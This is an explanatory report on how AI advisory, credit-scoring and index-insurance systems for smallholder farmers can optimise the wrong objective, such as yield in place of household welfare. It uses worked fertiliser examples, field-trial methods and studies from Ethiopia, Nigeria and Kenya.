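# Objective misspecification in AI decision support for smallholder farmers

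## Advice, credit and index insurance for smallholders, and what it means for their objective to be wrong

Smallholder farmers work small plots, mostly with family labour, and often eat part of what they grow. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of farms in the world above 570 million, most of them under two hectares and run by a family. Cash tends to be shortest at planting, when the family has to buy seed and fertiliser months before the harvest that will repay the expense. Most of these farms depend on rain. African smallholders often lack an adequate safety net when the rain fails (Hill and Kramer, *Scaling up crop insurance in Africa for climate resilience and agricultural transformation*, 2026). Many smallholder households also buy more food over a year than they sell, so a failed harvest both reduces their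 income and raises their food bill.

Software now helps decide what smallholders do in the field, whether lenders advance them money for inputs, and whether insurers pay them after a bad season. Developers design or judge each system by something they can measure, such as yield, loans repaid or questions answered. Objective misspecification means choosing the wrong measure, so that the system can improve on that measure while the farming household gains nothing or is worse off.

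### Three kinds of system

Farm advice traditionally comes from extension agents, advisers who visit farmers or train them in groups. Most countries have only one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* Digital advice is meant to fill that gap. In its simplest form, an agency prepares one text or recorded voice message for a district, say on when to sow, and sends it to every phone on a list. A fertiliser calculator needs more information: the crop, the location or a soil test, and sometimes prices. It combines these with an equation for how yield responds to each nutrient and searches for the best amount to apply.

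Chatbots start from the farmer's question. Collis and colleagues describe a bean grower in Embu County, Kenya, who phones a service and asks in Swahili when to plant. One model transcribes the speech and another translates it into English. A classifier then tags the question as about beans and needing weather data, and the system fetches a forecast. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, finds planting advice in a library of farming documents and composes a reply that fits the forecast. The system translates the reply into Swahili and plays it to the farmer as speech five to eight seconds after the question.

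Lenders use credit scoring when they advance farmers seed and fertiliser, or the money to buy them, to be repaid after harvest. The lender collects records of past borrowers, which may include earlier loans, mobile-money use and satellite estimates of the plot, and labels each loan as repaid or defaulted. A model learns which features were associated with repayment and estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay. The lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off, or uses the score to set the size and price of the loan.

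Index insurance grew out of problems with an older kind of crop insurance. According to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), governments in the twentieth century often insured farmers' actual yields. Because yields depend on effort as well as weather, this cover weakened farmers' incentive to prevent losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. An index policy pays according to a measurement that the individual farmer can barely influence, if at all. For example, a policy might start to pay when seasonal rainfall drops below 300 mm and pay in full at 100 mm. For rainfall R between those limits, it pays a share of the insured sum equal to (300 − R) / 200, so a season with 200 mm brings half, whatever happened on any one field. Other contracts use harvests across an area. Pula's *Products & Services* describes a version in which the insurer compares yields at the end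 of the season with a pre-set historical average for the whole agro-ecological zone. Index insurance avoids the cost of inspecting each farm, but a farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing, a mismatch known as basis risk.

### How many farmers they reach

Broadcast messages have by far the widest reach. In August 2026 an Indian minister told parliament that AI-based weather advice had reached about 52.8 million farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). Chat services are smaller but growing. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that FarmerChat, the non-profit's 16-language chatbot, had reached 1.6 million farmers and given 8 million answers by June 2026. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot in the Indian state of Maharashtra, had passed 3 million downloads by August, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms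 Farming in India* (2026). Virtual Agronomist, which draws up nutrient plans over WhatsApp, serves more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries by the World Bank's count. In many sub-Saharan countries, though, fewer than one farmer in ten uses any digital farming tool.

*Government pathways to transform agricultural insurance systems* (Aguilar, Moretti and Sing'oei, 2026) estimates that under 20 percent of the world's 608 million smallholders have farm insurance of any type, and adds that demand for index products is often limited to a minority of farmers. India's national crop insurance scheme alone protects over 41 million farmers, according to UNDP's *How India scaled crop insurance for millions of farmers* (2026). In Africa, the insurance company Pula reports in *Our Solutions in Action* that it had reached 24 million farmers by September 2026 and paid out $136.5 million. That is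 less than six dollars per farmer reached, although many of them will have had no loss to claim for.

Aguilar and colleagues cite an estimate that smallholders in Latin America, South and South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa need $323 billion of finance a year and get about $95 billion. Lenders hope that cheap credit scoring will let them serve some of the farmers who lack finance.

These totals count different things, and some are poor measures of use. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian advisory platform, had 29.5 million registered farmers in June 2026 but had handled only 1.92 million queries since its launch in 2021, or about one for every fifteen registered farmers, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). 60 Decibels (2025), a firm that surveyed FarmerChat users in Kenya, warns that registrations and downloads do not reflect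 what farmers experience. Effects on farms are even less well documented. IndiAgri reports that the minister who gave the figure of 52.8 million also said the government had not specifically assessed what AI had done for the sector.

### Where an objective sits

An objective is what a system's builders or managers set it up to increase, and it is sometimes a formula. A fertiliser calculator, for example, contains an optimiser, a routine that tries different rates and keeps the best, and someone has to define "best". If Y(x) is the expected yield at fertiliser rate x, the optimiser might maximise Y(x), or it might maximise pY(x) − wx, where p is the price of the crop and w the price of fertiliser. These two objectives can lead to different advice even when the agronomy is the same.

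A credit model's objective is defined by its label, the outcome the model learns to predict. If the label is "repaid on time", training treats a family that repaid from a good harvest the same as a family that sold its goats to repay. The yield-loss records that insurers use to fit an index play a similar role, and the index can only be as relevant as those records.

Developers have no single formula for good farm advice, so they rate language models' answers, and the rating rubric becomes the objective. Collis and colleagues asked agronomists to score answers from several models on factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. These criteria are sensible, but they don't measure whether a farmer who followed the answer ended the season better off.

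The last place an objective can be found is outside the software. Managers choose which version of a service to keep and funders choose which service to pay for, and both need some measure of performance, such as downloads, return visits, satisfaction or cost per user. The World Bank describes MahaVISTAAR's downloads as proof that farmers are eager for fast, reliable advice. If a team tries ten versions and keeps whichever brings the most users back, the product will drift towards return visits much as it would if a programmer had written that goal into the code. A technical review can easily miss this kind of objective because it examines the code, while managers and funders make these choices in meetings.

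### When the objective is wrong

The outcome that matters here is household welfare, meaning how well the farming household lives over time. It includes what the household consumes, the risks it bears, its labour and health, and the future productivity of its land. Hardly anyone can measure all of that every season, so builders use a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare but always leaves out some part of it. The objective is misspecified when the target itself is at fault, so that doing better on it can leave the people served no better off or worse off.

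Suppose a hypothetical maize farmer's yield, in kilograms per hectare, is Y(x) = 1,200 + 24x − 0.1x², where x is kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. A calculator set to maximise yield recommends 120 kg of nitrogen, for a harvest of 2,640 kg. If nitrogen costs $1.50 a kilogram and maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram, profit peaks at 90 kg of nitrogen, for a harvest of 2,550 kg. The extra 30 kg of nitrogen that the calculator recommends costs the farmer $45 and adds 90 kg of maize, worth $22.50.

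In this case, the yield curve is accurate and the optimiser found its peak, but the rate at that peak is unprofitable. Improving the curve would only make the estimate of that rate more precise, so the fix is to change what the calculator maximises.

A wrong prediction needs a different fix from a wrong objective. Suppose the programmers did set the calculator to maximize profit, but took the yield curve from a research station, and this farmer's acid soil responds to nitrogen only half as strongly. The calculator still recommends 90 kg, while the most profitable rate on this field is 60 kg. Measurements from fields like this one would correct the curve, and therefore the advice, without changing the objective.

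The advice may also be right but the farmer unable to follow it. Ninety kilograms of nitrogen costs $135, and a household with $30 to spend can buy only 20. Collis and colleagues report that, in a survey of more than 800 users of AI advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or of available inputs. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates maize, and recommends a spray she can't afford. A loan or a cheaper supply might solve the problem without changing the advice. But if the service could have asked about the budget, it could have aimed for the best use of $30, and a calculator that ignores the budget also has the wrong objective. Collis and colleagues lean towards that reading. They take the survey result as a sign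 that the information did not always fit the farmer's circumstances, and also that advice needs to be combined with other services.

Finally, a system may openly serve someone other than the farmer. Pethe notes that commercial input dealers fill part of the gap left by public advisers in India, and that their sales depend on what they recommend. If a dealer's app pushes 120 kg of nitrogen because the dealer sells nitrogen, it is doing what its owner wants. The farmer has good reason to object, but the problem is a conflict of interest, and the natural remedies are disclosure, regulation and independent advice. Here, misspecification means that a system's builders or sponsors intend to serve the household but have chosen a target that fails to do so.

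In the maize example, yield and profit rise together from zero up to 90 kg of nitrogen, so yield would look like an excellent guide to anyone watching farmers who use small amounts. Above 90 kg, profit falls while yield keeps rising to its peak, which is where an optimiser told to maximise yield will end up. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise it, which the economist Charles Goodhart observed in British monetary policy in 1975. It can also happen when people are judged by a measure and change their behaviour to raise it. Local farm science centres signed up 28.9 million of Kisan Sarathi's 29.5 million registered farmers. If a ministry rewarded centres for registrations, staff could enrol every visitor and raise the count without giving any more advice. There is no evidence that this happened, and Goodhart's law describes only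 a tendency. How soon a measure fails depends on how closely it is tied to the outcome and how strongly people optimise it, which has to be measured in the field.

### How to read a field trial

Figures from the services themselves seldom show whether farmers benefit. Digital Green reports that 70 percent of FarmerChat's active users apply advice within 30 days, but active users are people who already found the service worth using. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31 to 52 percent of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation in response to AI-based monsoon forecasts sent to 38.8 million phones. That is better evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the farmers who adjusted were better off than they would have been otherwise.

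A randomised trial provides the missing comparison. Researchers list eligible farmers, use a lottery to decide who is offered the service, and later measure the same outcomes in both groups. Because chance alone determined the groups, they should be alike on average in soil, wealth and skill, so a later difference too large to be luck is the effect of the offer. In a cluster-randomised trial, the lottery assigns whole villages or farmer groups. The main reason is that users often pass advice on to their peers, as Collis and colleagues found. If neighbours were in opposite groups, some of the benefit would reach the comparison group and the trial would understate the effect.

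Clustering reduces precision, because farmers in one village share weather, soil and markets. With m farmers per village and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so a trial with 2,000 farmers has about the precision of one that drew 690 independently. Many trials of farm advice have wide margins of error for this reason. A result described as "no significant effect" may be compatible with a useful gain or with a loss, so readers need to consider the margin of error as well as the average.

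Most trials report an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average outcome among everyone assigned to receive the offer minus the average among everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not they used the service. If 40 percent of farmers offered a chatbot use it and each user gains 100 kg of maize, the intent-to-treat effect is 40 kg. Comparing users with non-users would give a larger but less reliable estimate, since keen or better-off farmers are more likely to take up a new service and might have harvested more anyway. If the offer changes outcomes only through use, researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups, here 40 kg / 0.4 = 100 kg. For a government deciding whether to pay for a service, the effect on users matters less than the intent-to-treat effect, because some farmers will ignore the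 service outside the trial too.

Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that the researchers measured the right outcome. If they ran a flawless trial of the two maize calculators but recorded only yield, they would choose the one that loses the farmer $22.50 a hectare.

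## Stating what the system should do for the farming household

The work starts with defining household welfare in writing, because yield and profit can be judged as proxy targets only by comparing them with it.

### A benchmark, term by term

Economists usually model a farming household as valuing food, other goods, leisure and health, and as producing much of what it lives on. With the future of the land added, a benchmark covering n seasons looks like this:

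W = E[ Σₜ δᵗ ( u(cₜ) − v(hₜ) − d(zₜ) ) + δⁿ V(sₙ) ]

W is household welfare, and E is the average over everything the household cannot predict, such as rain, pests and prices. Σₜ sums over the seasons from 0 to n − 1. In season t the household consumes cₜ, which includes the maize it eats as well as the things it buys, and u(cₜ) is the benefit, or utility, of that consumption. The household works hₜ hours, and v(hₜ) is the burden of that work, including the effort and the loss of whatever else its members could have done with the time. Expected harm to health, d(zₜ), depends on exposures zₜ, such as spraying pesticide without gloves. The discount factor δ, usually a little below 1, gives later seasons less weight. The soil's condition after the last season is sₙ, and V(sₙ) is the value of land in that condition. Without this last term, the plan that maximizes W would exhaust the soil by the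 final season.

The shape of the utility function u determines how risk affects the household's welfare. An extra $10 helps a hungry family more than a comfortable one, so u rises more slowly as consumption grows, and a bad season lowers utility more than an equally large windfall raises it. The certainty equivalent expresses this in money, as the sure income that a household would value as much as a given risky one.

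Suppose an input-heavy plan leaves a family $900 after a good season and $100 after a bad one, with equal chances, for an average of $500. If the family's utility from c dollars is u(c) = √c, its average utility is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, the same as from a certain $400. The plan's certainty equivalent is therefore $400, which is $100 less than its average, so the risk costs the family $100. A cautious plan that leaves them $420 every season would suit them better, but a calculator that maximises expected profit would choose the input-heavy one.

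The answer also depends on the family's savings. With the more sharply curved u(c) = ln c, the risky plan is worth only $300 to a family with no savings. If the same family has $1,000 saved, the plan is worth about $446, because a bad season no longer threatens its meals. The family should then take the risk, even though its crop, soil and preferences are the same.

### What yield, profit and income leave out

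Yield is only one of the things that determine consumption. It leaves out what the farmer paid for inputs, how many hours the family worked and, if the target is average yield, how bad the bad years are. Expected profit subtracts purchased inputs, which was enough to correct the advice in the maize example. But a $900 season still makes up for a $100 one, and nutrients taken out of the soil still count as a gain. Profit also normally omits family labour, because the household pays no cash for it.

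Researchers often leave out the cost of labour too. Economists writing on the development research site VoxDev examined 106 studies that measured the profits or revenue of self-employed people in low-income countries. Most of the studies ignored the cost of these people's own labour or set it to zero. Based on an experiment with farming households in western Kenya, Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2025) estimate that 60 percent of the market wage is a reasonable rule of thumb for the value of self-employed people's time.

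A hypothetical planting method adds $60 to cash profit and needs 30 extra days of family work, in a place where casual labourers earn $3 a day. If family time is free, the method gains the household $60. At the full market wage it loses $30, and at 60 percent of the wage it gains $6. An adviser that leaves labour out implicitly values a day of family work at zero.

Household income includes wages and trade as well as farm profit, but the total hides how income is divided within the household. It could rise from $400 to $420 while the husband's share rises from $200 to $300 and the wife's falls from $200 to $120. To reflect that change, the benchmark needs a separate u for each household member, and someone has to decide how much weight each person gets.

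Newer systems combine several targets. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) presents a crop adviser that issues new farm-specific recommendations each week. A language model sets bounds on the search, and an optimiser looks within them for the recommendation with the highest reward, testing each candidate in the crop simulator APSIM. The reward function combines yield, efficient use of nitrogen and water, and economic feasibility. This is closer to the benchmark than yield alone, and the nitrogen component may protect the soil to some extent. But the reward function omits family labour, health and any penalty for bad seasons, and a crop simulator cannot show what happens to them.

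### What optimisation does to the things a target omits

Leaving something out of an objective does not always do harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when it does in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Every attribute uses some of a shared, limited capacity. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

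Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed capacity to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually push the person's utility to that level or below if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed exactly when sufficiently extreme changes to the world are always either impossible or undesirable. One sufficient condition is, roughly, diminishing returns, where the utility gained from spending another unit of capacity on an attribute falls toward zero as the person gets more of that attribute.

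In a simple farm example, a family has 100 days of labour to divide between maize and everything else, including child care, paid work and rest. If it spends m days on maize, its welfare is √m + √(100 − m), which is 13.4 at 20 days. An adviser judged on maize alone urges more, and welfare rises to 14.1 at 50 days, then falls to 13.4 at 80 days and 10 at 100 days, even though the maize score rises throughout. Welfare falls no further than 10 because the family cannot spend fewer than zero days on everything else. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall to a disastrous level, and on a farm the most likely ones are food and health.

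Several of the assumptions fit farming well. Every practical target omits something the household values, and the household's goals compete for the same labour, cash, land and water. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since giving up an hour hurts a family more when it has few free hours left. Some improvements take nothing away from other goals, as when a farmer applies the same fertiliser at a better time, and the model allows for these until the constraint binds.

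The assumption that the system keeps optimising indefinitely is less realistic. Farmers can ignore advice, and many in the Kenya and Bihar survey lacked the means to follow it, so the pursuit of a bad target stops well short of its extreme. Farmers have less protection in credit and insurance, where they cannot overrule a score or an index. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarises referees' opinions for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern is justified for farm advice. The theorem shows that the damage will appear in whatever the target omits and the household has to trade away, but estimating its size requires field data.

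Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete target does not cause this loss if the machine has to hold the omitted attributes constant. Regularly revising the proxy can also produce steady gains, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions.

### Asking farmers what they want

The formula for W does not specify how much a household dislikes risk or a day of weeding. One way to find out is a choice experiment, which asks people to choose between packages so that they cannot call everything important.

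In *Maize Farmers' Preferences for ICT-based extension services*, Oyinbo, Maertens and colleagues describe a choice experiment they ran with 774 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria in 2016, while developers were still building a fertiliser tool called Nutrient Expert. Each farmer saw six picture cards. Each card showed two packages of advice, and the farmer could choose either one or keep to current practice. The packages differed in fertiliser rate, application method, seed type, cost, expected yield and the number of years in five when the harvest would fall below one tonne per hectare. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight farmers put on each feature.

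Farmers strongly preferred advice specific to their own field over their current practice. Beyond that, they split into two groups, and a model with a single set of preferences fitted their choices much worse than a model with two. The larger group, 63 percent, had more assets and better access to credit, and favoured fertiliser rates above their current ones. The other 37 percent wanted lower rates and lower costs, and disliked dibbling (placing fertiliser in holes by hand), which takes more work than scattering it.

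Both groups disliked bad years, but not equally. Dividing the weight on bad years by the weight on yield gives how much yield a farmer would give up to avoid one bad year in five. For the poorer group, this is about 2.2 tonnes per hectare, more than half the difference between the lowest and highest yields on the cards. For the better-off group, the estimate is 1.2 tonnes, with a wide margin of error (−2.1 to 7.9) that includes zero. In the published version of the study, *Farmers' preferences for high-input agriculture supported by site-specific extension services*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2019) conclude that tools should show how risky a recommendation is and let farmers switch between low-risk and high-risk options.

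The usual objection to such evidence is that farmers do not have to pay for what they choose. The researchers tried to limit this problem by reminding farmers of their budgets and by including current practice on every card. Still, the better-off group preferred more expensive packages, other things equal, which is hard to interpret as evidence about welfare. Oyinbo and colleagues suggest that farmers took a high price as a sign of quality, or that some ignored cost. The second explanation looks weaker, because the pattern persisted among farmers who reported considering every feature.

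Farmers' later behaviour answers the objection better. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) summarises a trial with 792 households in the same region. Some villages received field-specific advice, and others received the same advice plus information on how much prices and returns vary. Fertiliser spending rose significantly only where farmers had the extra information, so risk evidently mattered to them when real money was at stake. But nobody could have predicted from the cards that the information would make farmers spend more, and it concerned prices, whereas the cards had described harvests.

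The results also depend on whom researchers ask and what they put on the cards. Extension agents often operate these tools, and *Understanding decision support*, from the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), reports that agents in a separate Nigerian experiment preferred tools that were easy to use and gave an answer quickly. A tool optimised for those preferences would please agents but might not help farmers. CIMMYT found that 392 Mexican farmers it studied wanted training and support when they first used a tool and disliked sharing data with private companies. The benchmark above is therefore also incomplete, because it has no term for privacy.

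### Watching what farmers choose, or setting a standard for them

Observed choices avoid the problem of answers given with nothing at stake, because a farmer who misjudges a fertiliser purchase loses money. Development economics also has a tradition of relying on them. Roumasset (2024), in *The Microeconomics of Agricultural Development*, argues that claims of widespread inefficiency among farmers in developing countries rest on unsound methods. On that view, when a farmer rejects a recommendation, the model behind it should be questioned before the farmer's judgement. Roumasset also criticises models of farm risk that appear to rest on expected utility, for flawed theory and highly restrictive assumptions. This is a reason not to treat √c or ln c as a true description of any farmer's preferences, but it is a weaker objection to using the benchmark as a list of what a target must account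 for.

Observed choices can contradict one another. Agness and colleagues offered Kenyan households three kinds of trade: casual farm work for cash, cash for a lottery ticket with an irrigation pump as the prize, and work for the ticket. Someone who wants at least $2 for two hours' work and would pay at most $1 for a ticket should work no more than one hour to get it. The households' choices were not consistent in this way, so the value of their time depended on which trades an analyst looked at. Agness and colleagues respond by modelling the distortions they find when households exchange cash for either time or goods, and this model produces the 60 percent figure. The correction is useful, but it requires the analyst to judge which choices to trust, which cannot be determined from the choices alone.

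Poverty creates a second difficulty, because a farmer's purchases may reflect her budget rather than her preferences. If she buys 20 kg of nitrogen because she has only $30, a system trained on her purchases could treat the small purchase as her preference and keep recommending little fertiliser after a loan lets her afford more.

AI researchers have raised similar doubts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as the basic thing that AI should serve, partly because preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for fine-tuning language models on preferences treat them as uniform and fixed. In the Nigerian experiment, one group wanted more fertiliser than it was using and the other wanted less, so a system fitted to their average would serve neither.

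The alternative is an outside standard, such as enough food for everyone in the household all year. Its weakness is paternalism. A family may prefer to sell vegetables and use the money for school fees and maize, and an official who rewards home-grown calories would overrule that sensible plan. Defenders can reply that the standard can be a minimum, which leaves the family free to choose any plan that keeps everyone fed. A minimum also protects young children, who do not answer surveys or decide what to plant.

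Outside standards can also cover things other than food. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025) judges AI advice by whether it supports farmers' agency and shared learning. It finds that FarmerChat improves access and personalisation but leans towards individualised, one-way communication. A chatbot could score higher on every term in the benchmark and still do poorly by this standard.

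Farmers' own answers are the best starting point for an advisory tool on trade-offs they know well and whose consequences they bear, such as yield against risk or cash against labour. Their later behaviour can show where those answers were wrong. Fixed minimum standards make more sense for children's food and for health hazards that a farmer may be unable to detect.

### Women and men in the same household

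All of these methods are harder to apply when "the farmer" is two people. In *Pricing inclusive digital extension services*, Njoroge, Fisher and Mpande (2026) studied 560 active users of Atubandike, a Zambian service that combines recorded voice messages with support from people in the village. Women were willing to pay significantly less for it than men, even after the researchers allowed for socioeconomic differences, and the gap was widest for married women.

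Women may be willing to pay less because they control less money or because the advice is less useful to them. The especially low figures for married women would make sense if husbands hold the cash, but the study does not separate the two explanations. Until someone does, a developer who measures a service's value by willingness to pay risks designing it for whoever controls the household's money.

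Women would also pay more for versions with village-based helpers and community meetings than for digital messages alone. Those versions cost more to run, and Njoroge and colleagues conclude that fees most farmers could afford would not cover the recurrent costs. A company that depended on subscriptions would therefore have a reason to drop the helpers and meetings, which women valued most, and its revenue figures might improve if it did.

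## Choosing between yield, profit and risk-adjusted return as the target of crop advice

A single curve of the extra grain produced by each amount of nitrogen is enough to work out the best nitrogen rate for yield, for profit, and for a family that could not cope with a bad season. These three rates can differ widely, so even an adviser with perfect knowledge of the crop has to choose between them.

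### Three rates from one curve

Suppose that applying N kilograms of nitrogen per hectare adds 20N − 0.05N² kilograms of grain to the harvest, and that 1 kg of nitrogen costs as much as 6 kg of grain. The next kilogram of nitrogen then adds 20 − 0.1N kg of grain. Yield peaks where this falls to zero, at N = 200, which is called the agronomic optimum. Profit peaks at the economic optimum, N = 140, where the last kilogram of nitrogen adds 6 kg of grain, just enough to cover its cost.

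Raising nitrogen from 140 to 200 kg adds 180 kg of grain but costs the equivalent of 360 kg, so the farmer recovers half of the extra spending, as in the earlier maize example. The proportion is the same for any quadratic yield curve, because the value of the grain added by each extra kilogram of nitrogen falls in a straight line from the price of that kilogram at the economic optimum to zero at the agronomic optimum.

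Now suppose that in one season in four the rain fails and the crop does not respond to nitrogen. The farmer pays for the fertiliser every season but gains from it in only three out of four, so expected profit is 0.75(20N − 0.05N²) − 6N, which peaks at N = 120. The chance of failure has the same effect on the best rate as raising the price of nitrogen from 6 to 8 kg of grain per kilogram (6 / 0.75 = 8). This correction applies even to a farmer who does not mind risk.

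Risk aversion lowers the best nitrogen rate further. A family with one hectare might have other income worth 1,000 kg of grain a season, including the grain it would harvest without fertiliser. If its utility is the logarithm of what it has to live on, its certainty equivalent is highest at about 75 kg of nitrogen. If its other income were worth 4,000 kg, the best rate would be about 110 kg.

| What the rate maximises | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Profit in a normal season (kg of grain) | Profit if the crop does not respond | Expected profit |
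|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 200 | 800 | −1,200 | 300 |
| Profit, ignoring failure | 140 | 980 | −840 | 525 |
| Expected profit | 120 | 960 | −720 | 540 |
| Certainty equivalent, poorer family | 75 | 769 | −450 | 464 |

At the yield-maximising rate, a failed season costs the poorer family more than all its other income. Reducing the rate from 120 to 75 kg lowers expected profit by 76 kg and the loss in a failed season by 270 kg. The calculation still overstates the case for fertiliser because it holds other income constant. A drought severe enough to cancel the response to nitrogen would usually shrink the rest of the harvest too.

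Economists seldom know a family's utility function, so many use a rule of thumb based on the marginal value-cost ratio. This is the value of the grain from the last kilogram of nitrogen divided by the cost of that kilogram. Profit peaks where the ratio is 1, and requiring a ratio of 2 leaves a margin for bad seasons. In this example, the last kilogram of nitrogen would have to add 12 kg of grain, so the nitrogen rate drops to 80 kg.

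### Do Ethiopian maize farmers use too little nitrogen?

Assefa, Reidsma and colleagues (2021), in *Farm- and community-level factors underlying the profitability of fertiliser usage*, estimated these rates for smallholders in two Ethiopian regions, Oromia and Amhara. They surveyed 735 households with 3,808 maize plots over two seasons and fitted a quadratic response to nitrogen that could vary with rainfall, seed variety, phosphorus, manure and several other management factors. Nitrogen cost 22 birr a kilogram on average and maize sold for 5.9, so 1 kg of nitrogen cost the same as 3.7 kg of maize.

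The nitrogen rate that maximized yield averaged 209 kg per hectare, and the rate that maximized profit averaged 145 kg. Farmers applied an average of 88 kg, very close to the average optimum after allowing for risk aversion. An adviser aiming at yield would therefore tell the average farmer to add 121 kg, one aiming at profit would suggest adding 57 kg, and one that allowed for risk would suggest almost no change.

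Targeting yield instead of profit would cost farmers money. On a quadratic curve with these average optima, going from the profit optimum of 145 kg to the agronomic optimum of 209 kg would cost about 1,400 birr per hectare and return about 700 birr of maize, a loss of about $28 at the exchange rate of the time. A service that measures farmers against the agronomic optimum will describe nearly all of them as under-applying, and the further its advice takes them past 145 kg, the more money they will lose.

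The agronomic optimum also varied widely around the average, from zero to 344 kg of nitrogen. Farmers applied less than the economic optimum on 80 percent of fields, but on the remaining fifth, more nitrogen would not have raised profit. Intercropped and manured fields needed less nitrogen, while phosphorus and improved varieties made nitrogen more productive.

The match between 88 kg and the risk-adjusted figure is weaker evidence than it looks that these farmers had already found the right rate for their circumstances. Studies in this literature usually allow for risk by requiring a value-cost ratio of 2 or more. On a quadratic curve, raising the required ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the rate by as much as raising it from 0 to 1 did, so the averages imply about 145 − 64 = 81 kg. That figure reflects a convention about acceptable returns rather than a measurement of how these households feel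 about risk. A required ratio of 3, which some researchers prefer for rain-fed farms, would imply a much lower rate.

A shortage of cash could produce the same behaviour, since farmers' purchases depend on their budgets as well as their preferences. The distinction matters because a loan would help a household short of cash use more fertiliser, whereas a cautious household may need insurance. Assefa and colleagues mention missing credit markets as one explanation other researchers have given for low fertiliser use, but the average rates they report cannot be used to distinguish this explanation from risk aversion.

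Estimation error is another reason for caution. The average plot received 88 kg of nitrogen with a standard deviation of 69, so few plots can have received 209 kg, and where the yield peak falls depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Farmers may also put more fertiliser on fields that they know respond well, which would make nitrogen look more productive than it is elsewhere. The researchers adjusted for unobserved differences that stay constant over time, but survey data cannot rule out the effects of unobserved differences that change over time. They also valued maize at its average price over the year, so the economic optimum is lower than reported for a farmer who has to sell straight after harvest, when grain is usually cheap.

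None of this makes yield a better target. The Ethiopian evidence justifies telling some farmers that more nitrogen would probably raise their average profit, provided the advice also includes what they would lose in a bad year.

### Where fertiliser pays, and in how many years

*Mapping expected returns to fertilizer investments across Sub-Saharan Africa* (Gebrekidan and Chamberlin, 2025) applies machine learning to maize trials and maps of soil, climate, and local fertiliser and maize prices to predict the yield gain and net return at each location. At commonly recommended rates, expected returns are low or negative in many areas, and the agronomic and economic optima differ systematically. This extends the Ethiopian finding to places where a standard recommendation loses money even in an average year.

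An expected return does not show how often farmers lose money. In *Mapping the risky returns to smallholder fertilizer investments in Africa*, Gebrekidan, Chamberlin and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the whole distribution of returns, including price swings, crop failure and the tendency of bad harvests and prices to move together. Areas with high expected returns often also have a substantial chance of financial loss. They use the term "risk traps" for places where fertiliser raises yields but is a poor investment for a cautious farmer. Ranking places by average profit would direct fertiliser programmes to some of these places.

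Another way to include risk is to count the years in which fertiliser gives a good return. Researchers writing for UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, call fertiliser "robustly profitable" in a region if it returns at least 30 percent in at least 70 percent of years. They contrast this with the more common test of whether the average return reaches 30 percent. Their test is easy to explain, but it ignores how bad the other years are. In the worked example, fertiliser responds in 75 percent of seasons. Even the yield-maximising rate of 200 kg passes, because it returns 67 percent in those seasons, although it brings a total loss in the others. If the crop failed one season in three, every rate would fail the test. The test can help a ministry decide where to promote fertiliser, but it is a poor way to choose how much a family should buy.

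Ragasa, Takeshima and colleagues (2025) studied maize response in six countries using large farm surveys, many of them nationally representative. In most of the countries, an extra kilogram of nitrogen produced only 4 to 7 kg of maize, compared with 15 to 20 kg in Ghana and Uganda. At market prices, using more fertiliser would be profitable in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, but not in Malawi or Tanzania. A low response can still be profitable if nitrogen is cheap, as it was in the Ethiopian survey. At the price ratio of 6 in the worked example, a response of 4 kg would lose money and 7 kg would barely cover the cost.

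Subsidies had made fertiliser more profitable for farmers in Malawi and Tanzania, and Ragasa and colleagues suggest that Malawi could cut its 80 percent subsidy substantially without removing the incentive to use fertiliser. When there is a subsidy, a developer has to decide whose profit to maximise. With an 80 percent subsidy in the worked example, the farmer pays only 1.2 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, and the most profitable rate rises from 140 to 188 kg. The extra 48 kg of nitrogen add 173 kg of grain but cost the farmer 58 kg of grain and the government 230 kg, so the farmer gains while the country as a whole loses. An adviser that serves the household should use the price the household pays, but its advice will be wrong as soon as the subsidy ends unless someone updates that price.

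### Prices and prediction errors

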